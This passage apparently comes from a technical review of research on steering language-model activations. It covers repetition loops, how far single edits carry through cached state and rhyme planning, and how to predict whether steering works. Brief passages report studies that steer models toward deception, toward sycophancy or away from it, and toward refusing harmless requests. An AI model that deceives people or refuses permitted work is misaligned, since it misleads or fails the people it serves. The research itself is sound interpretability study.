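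Removing induction heads also impairs in-context learning, because models use these heads to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers showed the model ten labelled sequences, some with a pattern, such as "XHXH", and some without, then asked it to label a new one. Across five versions of this task, removing the top 3 per cent of heads lowered the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly by 53 to 77 percentage points. The model got better at labelling sequences without a pattern, so part of the drop came from a shift towards that label, but these gains were smaller than the losses.

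Removing repetition neurons offered a better compromise when they were in the middle layers. Removing those in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40 per cent, but removing 250 of them also lowered the score on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 points. Removing middle-layer neurons also reduced repetition, and removing 250 of them lowered that score by only 2 to 7 points. On translation into English, removing the middle-layer neurons changed the BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, by less than 1 point. Removing the late-layer neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points.

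Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the late repetition neurons. Removing both caused larger losses than removing either alone, with losses of over 90 per cent on three of the five tasks. But removing two components that act independently could also cause a larger loss than removing one. A more direct test would be to remove the heads and check whether the neurons become less active.

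### SAE features and harmless repetition

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for repetition features in three models (*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*). In two layers of each model, they amplified one feature at a time while the model answered questions. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting answers scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words. Normal answers also score above zero because they repeat words like "the".

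The table gives average scores when the researchers edited all the repetition features they had found in one layer. "Lists" are questions that ask for many items, and "facts" are ordinary factual questions.

| Model and questions | No edit | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, lists | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
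| GPT-2 Small, facts | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, lists | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lists | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Amplification had a large effect partly because Yao and colleagues chose these features for causing repetition when amplified, and drew the comparison features from those that failed the same test. Suppression is a fairer test because they did not use it to choose the features. It reduced repetition on list questions but had little effect on factual ones, where there was less repetition to remove. The researchers edited the model before asking the questions, so these results also concern preventing repetition rather than stopping it once it has started.

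The features that appeared in more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics, so some of them may work like the hair feature from the first section. For example, amplifying a feature for names could cause repetition by making the model write too many names, without affecting copying itself.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, looked for features that respond to repetition itself by comparing each feature's activity at the first and last occurrences of a repeated token. Because the token is the same in both places, the difference is more likely to reflect the repetition than the word. In Qwen3-8B, one such feature was near zero in normal text but rose sharply around the start of a loop and stayed high.

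The Qwen team then steered with these features. Amplifying them caused repetition in responses that otherwise had none, and suppressing them made repetition less common in cases prone to it. The team measured how often repetition occurred, which doesn't distinguish loops that never began from loops that ended early.

The same features were active in harmful and harmless repetition, although the team had expected them to differ. They were active when a user asked the model to repeat a request before answering it, and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. Training a model to suppress these features could therefore make it worse at quoting and copying, much as removing induction heads made Llama worse at recognising patterns.

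Instead, the team deliberately used the features to cause repetition during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards. Endless repetition is too rare in ordinary answers for the model to learn much from it, so the team added one steered, repetitive answer to each question's group. In three models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, repetition fell faster and much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on a multilingual maths test rose by 2 to 6 points during training, while scores for following instructions fell by 1 to 2 points.

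The team first tried steering the model towards better answers and training on those, but steering alone could not produce correct multi-step reasoning. Repetitive answers are much easier to produce because the model only has to copy earlier text.

### A single coordinate for repetition

Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, tried to describe repetition with one number that changes from token to token. They began with 12,000 texts from 11 models. At low temperatures, most texts kept returning to the same or similar sentences. Such repetitive texts became a minority above a temperature between about 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the model.

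They then studied the base version of Llama-3.1-70B in detail. From a single prompt, they generated texts of up to 300 tokens at 14 temperatures, using ten random seeds to find a direction and ten others to test it. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. After discarding the first 16 tokens of each text, they calculated

x_n = u · (h_n − h̄)

where h_n is the normalised activation just before the model chooses the next token, and h̄ is its average over the training texts. The direction u, which has length 1, points from the average activation in the least repetitive quarter of the training texts to the average in the most repetitive quarter. A high x_n therefore means that the activation resembles those from repetitive text.

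On the 140 test texts, a text's average x_n had a rank correlation of 0.933 with how repetitive the text was. Much of this correlation reflects temperature, which affects both. Once the researchers subtracted the average at each temperature, the correlation was 0.565, so x_n also tracks repetition among texts generated at the same temperature.

#### From one token to the next

Johnson and colleagues propose that the coordinate approximately follows a simple rule, or reduced map:

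x_{n+1} ≈ a + b x_n − c x_n³ + κ x_{n−1} + η_n

A positive constant a favours repetition. The feedback term b carries the current value forward, and the cubic term, with c above zero, keeps it from growing without limit. The term κ adds a short memory, and η_n covers everything else, including sampling randomness.

Such a rule could explain how a brief edit starts a lasting loop. With invented values of b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, and the other terms set to zero, the coordinate has two stable values, −1 for varied text and 1 for repetitive text. If an edit moves it from −1 to −0.2, it drifts back to −1. If the edit moves it to 0.2, it rises to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94 over the next five tokens and settles at 1, even though the edit has ended.

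The data don't show that the model has two such states. A straight line predicted the next value from the current value alone about as well as more complex curves did. A straight-line map can have at most one stable value, and a brief push away from that value would fade. There is better evidence for memory, since including the previous value improved predictions at all 14 temperatures, by 1.1 to 8.0 per cent.

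#### Steering along the coordinate

To test whether the direction affects the text, the researchers steered along it at strengths (α) of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and at three temperatures. The edits began after the first 16 tokens and continued as the model wrote. At α = 0, the code reproduced the unedited texts exactly, as it should. On average, each one-unit increase in α raised the share of repeated sequences by 5.6 percentage points. At temperature 1, where unedited texts contained little repetition, an α of 2 raised the share by 25.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 43.

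At temperature 1, this is evidence that a sustained edit can start repetition, because there was usually no loop to strengthen. The experiment doesn't show whether a negative α could end an established loop. Most loops take more than sixteen tokens to form, so the negative edits also began before the loops they might have prevented.

Johnson and colleagues also steered along four directions perpendicular to u. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and temperature, the change in repetition had a correlation of 0.199 with the immediate change in x_n, but 0.842 with the change in x_n after the model had continued writing. The immediate size of an edit along a direction that tracks a behaviour was therefore a poor predictor of its eventual effect on the text.

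This does not show that the later change in the coordinate causes the repetition. The researchers built the coordinate to be high in repetitive text, so any edit that makes the text repetitive should raise it later, however the edit works. The 0.842 may largely restate the link between the coordinate and repetition already found in unedited text. To separate the effects of the coordinate from those of the text, a researcher could hold the text fixed while editing, or let the text change while keeping the coordinate at its normal value.

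The results also come from one prompt and ten test seeds. Repetitive continuations of the same prompt may repeat similar sentences, so the direction could partly encode the content of those sentences. Testing the direction on other prompts would show whether it represents repetition more generally.

### More dimensions and more models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, used several dimensions instead of one to look for repetition in 23 models from four families. In each model, they trained a classifier to distinguish repetitive from normal text using as few neurons as possible, and it selected between 20 and 61. They then found the main axes along which these neurons' activity varied, and they call this set of axes a chart.

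These charts are only moderately compact. On average, three axes captured 80 per cent of the variation, but reaching 90 per cent took 17 axes for a set of about 37 neurons. The researchers edited the activity h of the selected neurons by amplifying the part that lies within the chart:

h′ = h + αUUᵀh

The columns of U are the axes, so setting α to 1 doubles the part of the representation along them. A second edit, tested separately, multiplied the activity of individual selected neurons. Both edits increased repetition in all 23 models, which is much broader evidence than a result from one prompt in one model.

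Across models, small increases in edit strength raised the log-odds of repetition by an average of 0.19 per unit for edits to the chart and 0.09 per unit for edits to the neurons. If the slope for chart edits held, doubling the chart component would raise a repetition rate of 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. The largest slope, 0.60, was in a model with half a billion parameters. In several models, the effect levelled off or slightly reversed at high strengths.

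Wang and colleagues applied these edits over stretches of text relevant to repetition and measured how often the output repeated. A positive slope could therefore mean that more loops began, existing loops became harder to leave, or both.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B to repeat more and measured how far the axes of its chart rotated. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, rotated them by an average of 28 degrees. Direct preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer one answer to another, rotated them by only 4 degrees. An edit found before preference training may therefore still work afterwards, while one found before fine-tuning may need updating. The researchers did not test whether an edit found in one version of the model works in another.

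### Removing the loop from the cache

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes which parts of the text a model can attend to, whereas the edits so far change how it processes the text. Once a loop is under way, the method removes the keys and values of repeated tokens from the cache. The repeated words stay in the output, but the model can no longer copy from them.

The method monitors the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a top probability that stays above 90 per cent. It acts only if at least two of these are present and the repetition has persisted. It then clears the cache of everything except the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text, and some recent text from outside the loop. If the loop soon returns, the method keeps less of the recent text next time.

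Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops, such as a request to extract data from long news articles in a strict format. With the full cache, 93.5 to 100 per cent of outputs ended in a loop, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 per cent with LoopGuard.

They also compared versions of the method that act at different times.

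| Version | Outputs ending in a loop | Average edits per output | Edits made early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 100% | 0 | – |
| Regular deletion, without waiting for a loop | 79.8% | 12.5 | 57.6% |
| Triggered by high confidence alone | 35.4% | 7.6 | 21.2% |
| Full method | 1.3% | 4.8 | 1.7% |

Here, the method worked less well before a loop began than during one. Given the growing log-odds, the opposite would be expected of an edit of fixed strength. The method probably has nothing useful to remove before a loop exists. Once a loop has formed, deleting the copies removes the source of the pressure to repeat, however strong it has become.

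Deletion can also fail if it restores the context that produced the loop, as it did with Gumaan's agents. LoopGuard also deletes part of the earlier text, so the model doesn't return to exactly the same context. H2O, a common way to reduce the cache's memory use, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. During a loop, these include the repeated tokens, and outputs looped at least as often with H2O as with the full cache.

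LoopGuard's near-total success partly reflects how Xu and colleagues counted loops. An output counted only if it had few distinct tokens, compressed well and ran to almost the full limit of 2,500 tokens, so one that looped for several hundred tokens and then recovered would not count. LoopGuard uses the same thresholds for distinct tokens and compression to decide when to act. On these prompts, the researchers measured repetition and length but not whether the answers were right. On a separate test of questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the full cache, so the deletions did no obvious harm there.

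The best time to interrupt a loop may depend on the type of edit. When Duan and colleagues interrupted loops of repeated statements by inserting guiding text, acting earlier usually worked better. In one 7-billion-parameter model, acting earlier raised the share of responses that finished from 80 to 88 per cent. LoopGuard made most of its deletions between 800 and 1,300 tokens into the output, and usually needed three to five per text because the model often began to loop again.

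## How far into a long text does an edit reach?

An edit at a single token can change text that the model writes much later. The experiments that trace how this happens mostly cover short distances, such as one line of verse. Researchers have also changed the content of whole stories, but by making edits at every token as the model wrote.

### Editing once or at every token

A one-time edit changes activations at one token position or a few neighbouring ones, while a continuous edit also changes the activations at each new token. If a continuous edit alters the end of a response, the changes made near the end may be responsible, so only one-time edits show how far an edit reaches.

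Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared brief steering with continuous steering across four models and five tasks. The brief steering began at the last prompt token and lasted for a short span, sometimes only that token. It often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, and it did less damage to the model's general abilities. It could also change the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning.

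One edited token can have the same effect on an attention head as an extra instruction in the prompt. If token j has weight a_j and value v_j, the head outputs

Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

Adding an instruction token p adds a_p v_p to the top of this fraction and a_p to the bottom. Editing an existing token n gives the same output if the edit changes its weight and value to

a′ = a_n + a_p and v′ = (a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

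Suppose n has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and p has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. A single token with a weight of 5 and a value of 4 can replace both exactly. But the weights depend on the query, which changes with each new token. If a later query gives n and p weights of 2 and 1, their weighted average falls to about 2.7, while the edited token still supplies 4. Zhu and Zhu prove that an exact match is possible under certain conditions for one head at one layer, and they bound the error as later queries change. This shows how a brief edit could imitate an instruction, but because a whole model has many heads and layers, it doesn't prove that the edit does so throughout a response.

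One-time edits may also remain usable at greater strengths. Belitsky and colleagues argue that continuous edits build up across tokens, but figures in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggest that where the edits are made also matters. In a Llama model, the largest usable steering factor was 80 for edits to either the last prompt token alone or every output token. It fell to 5 for all prompt tokens and to 3 for the prompt and output together. The pattern was the same in a Gemma model. Editing the whole prompt may do more harm because it leaves no unedited copy of the request for the model to attend to. The researchers chose these limits by trial, so the exact match at 80 may be a coincidence.

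### Written tokens and stored state

After a one-time edit ends, it can still affect later text through the words it changed or through the altered keys and values in the cache. Finlayson and colleagues' refusal edit could have worked through either.

A researcher can separate the edit's effect through the cache from its effect through the generated words by saving the text from an edited run and processing it again without the edit. This produces a new, unedited cache for the same words. The researcher can also process text from an unedited run with the edit applied. Together with the two original runs, this gives four conditions.

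| | Cache computed with the edit | Cache computed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the edited run | Both carriers | Written tokens only |
| Text from the unedited run | Stored state only | Neither |

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) sets out the comparison in the top row. A model writes about two options, with steering for one and without it for the other, and then chooses between them with steering switched off. If m is the margin by which it prefers the option it wrote about under steering, the contribution of stored state is

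m(original cache) − m(recomputed cache)

If the margin were 1.2 with the altered cache and 0.9 with the recomputed cache, stored state would contribute 0.3 and the words alone would account for 0.9. This comparison uses only text from steered runs, so testing whether the altered cache would have the same effect with other text also requires the bottom row.

An edit can change later text through the model's cache, even when it hasn't yet changed a word. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) tested this by editing a model just before it wrote a two-digit number. The model wrote 17 with the edit and 15 without it. Since the first digit was the same, the difference in the second must have come from the cache. The researchers also swapped cached entries between the two runs before the model processed the 1. Swapping only the values from the edited position produced about 54 per cent of the edit's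 effect, and swapping only the keys produced about 14 per cent.

Values may also be easier than keys to edit directly. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), adding steering vectors to both cached keys and cached values reduced the share of coherent outputs to 27 per cent at a strength of 1. Steering only the values worked, and doing so in the middle third of the layers was enough for the full effect. The model marks a token's position by rotating its key but not its value, so adding a vector averaged over keys from different positions may scramble that information. Keys can still be edited, since Belitsky and colleagues changed both keys and values at a chosen position and the text stayed coherent.

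Longer stretches of identical text can also have different stored states. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) compares caches for the same words, computed under instructions to adopt different personas. Replacing cached entries in the middle layers moved a later activation towards the target persona, with a score of 3.60, where positive values mean closer to the target. Replacing them in early layers gave a score of −1.09. This test measured activations, which can change without the persona showing in the text.

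How long an edit to stored state affects the text depends on whether later tokens attend to the edited position. If an attention head spread its attention evenly, one edited position would receive 1 per cent of it after 100 tokens and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. But a head that attends specifically to that position can give it the same weight however long the text gets.

### Changing a rhyme before the line begins

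Rhyming verse is a convenient test because a researcher can edit the model at the end of one line and check the last word of the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

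The researchers suppressed those features and amplified one for "green", which changed the final word only when they made the edit at the line break. Edits there also changed the words before it. After a line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced a line about the path of a lone white rabbit.

In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Some of the new lines fit poorly, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a couplet about a bot named Claude, which neither rhymes nor makes much sense. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Their tool may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always choose an ending in advance.

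#### Tests on other models

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues repeated the test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the difference between average activations for two groups of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ing" and "-ight", and added it at one token. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

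In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a similar divide by patching in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

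In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, but only Gemma 3 27B depended on the information stored there. The other models could attend directly to the rhyme word, which the edit at the line break left unchanged. In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching this route through five attention heads changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, close to the 63 per cent from replacing the whole activation at the best layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the results varied widely between pairs.

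The distance was also short, with the rhyming word coming on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies, so results from rhyme may not apply to prose.

#### What carries the new rhyme?

Both the written words and the altered state in the cache contribute to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested the words alone by removing the last word from the second line of each steered couplet and asking the models to complete it without seeing the first line. The models produced the steered rhyme about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines, and more often than chance. The words before the ending therefore favoured the new rhyme even without the altered cache.

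The model's stored state from earlier text had a large effect even when the text itself was held fixed. In one couplet, the first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, Gemma 2 9B preferred the ending "every trick" to "sun and rain" by 2.6 logits. Steering at the line break made it prefer "sun and rain" by 5.5 logits. Two attention heads transmitted most of the change. Setting only these heads' outputs to their values under steering produced 89 per cent of the shift in this example and 59 to 93 per cent across four examples.

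In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for the new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. To separate the effect of the text already written from that of the steering itself, they removed the last word from steered and unsteered lines and had the model fill it in with steering on or off, testing all four combinations.

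With steering on, the model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after a steered line as after an unsteered one, so the words written under steering added little to the effect. With steering off, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of the steered lines. In these models, the new rhyme seems to have depended mostly on stored state.

This is compatible with the results from Maar and colleagues, because the two tests kept different amounts of text. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, whose rhyme word still made the original ending more likely. Maar and colleagues removed that line, so even a weak preference in the second line could be detected.

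### Events further ahead in a story

Researchers can predict what a model will write further ahead than they have shown they can control it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 stories with four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model divided each story into about 12 events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mental state, a relationship between characters or the outside world. An event could have more than one label.

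At the end of each event, probes predicted the types of later events from the model's activations. In all four models, their predictions for at least the next four events were better than predictions based on how often each type occurs overall. But much of the information the probes used could also come from the text. A story about two feuding brothers makes a change in their relationship likely, whether or not the model has represented a particular scene in advance. When Jung and colleagues compared the probes with predictors that used only the text so far, the probes were reliably better only for the next event.

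They then steered two of the models along a probe's direction for events that change relationships. The table compares the models by average precision, a measure of how well the probe ranks events, where 1 is perfect.

| | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the next event's types | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Score from overall frequencies alone | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Events ahead with a reliable gain | 5 | 9 |
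| Steering changed relationship events as intended | In both directions | In neither direction |

In OLMo, a strong edit raised the share of relationship events by 17 percentage points or lowered it by 24, depending on the edit's direction. At double the strength, the edit raised the share by 26 points or lowered it by 33, but it also damaged some stories. Of 100 stories with the stronger positive edit, 8 had disruptive repetition and 7 contained no events. An edit in a random direction also lowered the share, so part of the drop from the negative edit probably came from general disturbance. In Gemma, strong edits in either direction lowered the share and often made the text break down, even though Gemma's events were easier to predict.

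These edits were continuous, so they don't show that an edit at one event can change the fourth event after it. Jung and colleagues measured the mix of events over the whole story, while the probes predicted events at particular distances. A direct comparison would require editing the model once, at the end of an event, and measuring the effect on each event that follows.

### Finding heads that control a whole response

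Some qualities, such as being in verse, are spread over a whole response rather than concentrated in one word. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, developed a way to find attention heads that influence such qualities. They start with pairs of prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and save the model's response to each. They then run the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt, and calculate

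score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

Both probabilities come from the patched run, and the model generates no new text at this stage. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small effects add up. A head that adds 0.05 at each of 100 tokens raises the total by 5, more than a head that adds 2 at a single token. The researchers score every head, then steer the ones with the highest scores. A faster version, which estimates all the scores from gradients, worked equally well.

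They compared this with choosing heads by probe accuracy. They trained a classifier on each head's output at the end of a prompt and response, then chose the heads whose classifiers best distinguished the two styles. They tested three models on writing in verse, refusing harmless requests and giving less sycophantic feedback. A steered response counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the intended quality, relevance and fluency.

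Averaged over all tests, causal selection succeeded 40 per cent of the time, probes 34 per cent and random heads 27 per cent. Setting heads to zero to find the important ones did no better than choosing at random, at 26 per cent. These averages cover 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of them poor, so they show how reliable each method is rather than its best performance.

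The advantage also depended on the kind of edit. The table gives success rates for verse. "Add" edits add the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to a head's output, and "overwrite" edits replace the output with a scaled average from verse prompts.

| Model and edit | Causal selection | Probe selection | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B, add | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| OLMo 2 13B, add | 34% | 12% | 11% |
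| SOLAR 10.7B, add | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen1.5 14B, overwrite | 20% | 45% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 13B, overwrite | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B, overwrite | 13% | 33% | 5% |

Selecting heads causally worked better for additive edits in all three models, but selecting them with probes worked much better for overwriting in two of the three. A head that works well for one kind of edit can therefore work poorly for another.

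The researchers applied these edits at the prompt's positions, so the edits could affect a long response only through the model's stored state and the tokens already written. But the score may depend mostly on the start of the response. When the model evaluates the fiftieth token of the verse response, the first 49 are already verse, which makes more verse likely whatever the patched head does. Scoring each token separately would show whether the head has a lasting influence or mainly starts the response in the right style.

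On new kinds of prompt, the best edits succeeded in 20 to 80 per cent of cases for verse, 40 to 80 per cent for refusal and 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy. On some tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a selected few, so finding the right heads isn't always necessary.

### Does a large immediate effect mean a lasting one?

The directions that most disturb the next token can also change the rest of the text, but other directions have effects that appear later. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied this in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. He divided each activation into four parts:

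h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F

P is the part along the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. D contains the few directions along which the remainder differs most between prompts, and S contains the next few. F is everything else and spans thousands of dimensions.

Rotating the activation within D changed the text immediately and often changed the kind of task the output performed. Rotating it within S changed the text only several tokens later and usually left the task the same. The directions in F are only weakly aligned with the next token, but disrupting F showed that the model depends on it at every step.

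Guda suggests that models use partly separate directions for immediate and future output. The flip condition offers a simpler explanation for the delay. His edits were persistent, and a weaker edit generally takes longer to reach a token whose logit margin is small enough for it to overcome. If one edit is strong enough to change half of all tokens and another only one in 20, the first would change the text at the second token on average and the other at the twentieth, even if neither direction had anything to do with future output. Comparing D and S at doses that disturb the next token equally would test this explanation.

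The results are also about disruption, which is easier than control. An edit that turns an answer into a different kind of text has a lasting effect, but it doesn't let a researcher choose the new text. In Johnson and colleagues' experiments, the immediate effect of an edit also poorly predicted repetition.

Rhyme provides better evidence that an edit can remain available without affecting every word. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that transmitted the new rhyme attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line. But they significantly affected the next token at only a few positions, usually near the end of the second line, where the choice of words determined whether the line could rhyme.

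## Can one predict whether an edit will work, and tell what it changed?

Researchers can partly predict whether steering will work from the examples used to compute the direction or from the model's activations a few tokens into an answer. It is harder to tell what a successful edit changed. An edit can raise the score of the intended answer by making a particular letter or word more likely, without changing how the model evaluates the question.

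### One vector, opposite effects

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector from 250 examples and added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. On 500 other prompts, they measured how much the vector changed the difference in logits between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't.

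On average, the gap moved in the intended direction, but it moved the other way on about a third of the prompts. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour, but none solved the reliability problem. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on how the model represents a behaviour than on the prompts used to elicit it.

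### Agreement among the examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, measures whether the training examples point the same way. If Δ_i is the difference in activations for example i, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences, their agreement is

(1/N) Σ_i cos(Δ_i, s)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The table works this out for two invented behaviours, each with two examples.

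| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (1, 3) and (1, −3) |
| Steering vector | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Agreement | 0.95 | 0.32 |

All four differences are equally long, but averaging preserves most of each difference for A and cancels most of it for B. Adding B's vector, (1, 0), can even move a new prompt slightly the wrong way, as it does when the prompt needs a change along (−1, 3).

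Among the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer prompts where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The vectors for steerable behaviours also stopped changing after fewer examples, so if a vector keeps changing as a researcher adds examples, the behaviour may be hard to steer.

Some of the larger effects may come from larger edits. In the example, the vector for A is three times as long as the one for B, and Braun added each vector at its full length. The differences for steerable behaviours were also longer to begin with. Edit size is less likely to explain the prompts that shifted the wrong way, because lengthening a small edit makes its effect larger without reversing it.

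Braun's other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' averages along that direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 apart, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 1, but 1 when both are 4. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours, they found a correlation of −0.045 between the separation of the two groups and the strength of the behaviour in steered text. But they measured the difference between the groups without dividing by the spread within each one, so the two cases above would have received the same score. They also rated free text, whereas Braun measured logits. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space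 of Language Models* (2026) includes measures that account for spread, and reports that simple separability measures correlate with steerability across model families after controlling for major confounders. So the spread probably matters, although the results could also disagree because one study rated free text and the other measured logits.

Similar measures can help choose a layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) compares the examples' differences with each other at the last prompt token in each layer. In the invented example, the cosine similarity between the two differences is 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B. Layers where the average similarity is high are good candidates for steering, and which layers these are varies widely between concepts.

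*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how accessible a concept is to the model's output at each layer. Across five models, this score had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering on a target word's probability. It may predict less well for edits that work indirectly, such as Nadaf's function vectors, which steered the model without promoting any particular word.

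### Which behaviours respond?

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. They used another language model to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each response showed the intended behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
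| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can amplify dispositions a model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, since a single added vector carries little biographical detail. But they steered only at layer 15, and other layers might suit other behaviours. The ranking also changes within the paper. In their experiment on steering strength, character types and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower.

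These ratings also don't measure damage to the text. Across all behaviours, steered responses averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted ones. Damage could even raise some behaviour ratings. The hallucination score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, but a model that is no longer answering the question may also invent more. In Raj's experiments, hallucination rose whichever way he steered.

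Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, counted an edit as successful only if the response both showed the concept and coherently answered the prompt. They generated 1.4 million responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. In Gemma 2 2B, steering along the mean difference succeeded 12 per cent of the time for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, 27 per cent for personas and topics, and 30 per cent for habits such as asking a clarifying question. The other two models also did worst on surface features. These rates are low partly because they include strengths that were too weak or too strong for the concept.

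### Forecasting success during generation

The best steering strength varied so much between concepts that Fan and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of each attempt before the model had finished writing. They generated the first six tokens with steering, then passed the same tokens through the model without it. Because the text is identical in both passes, any difference between the activations comes from the edit. They measured these differences at several layers and tokens, and how the differences changed from one token to the next. A classifier then used these measurements to predict whether the full response would succeed, lack the concept, or fail to answer the prompt coherently.

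The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most cases of an outcome and rarely predicts that outcome wrongly. For mean-difference vectors, the F1 score averaged over the three outcomes was about 0.80 for concepts the classifier had trained on and 0.72 for new ones. Always predicting the same outcome would score at most 0.33. The classifier was most reliable at recognising edits that would be too strong.

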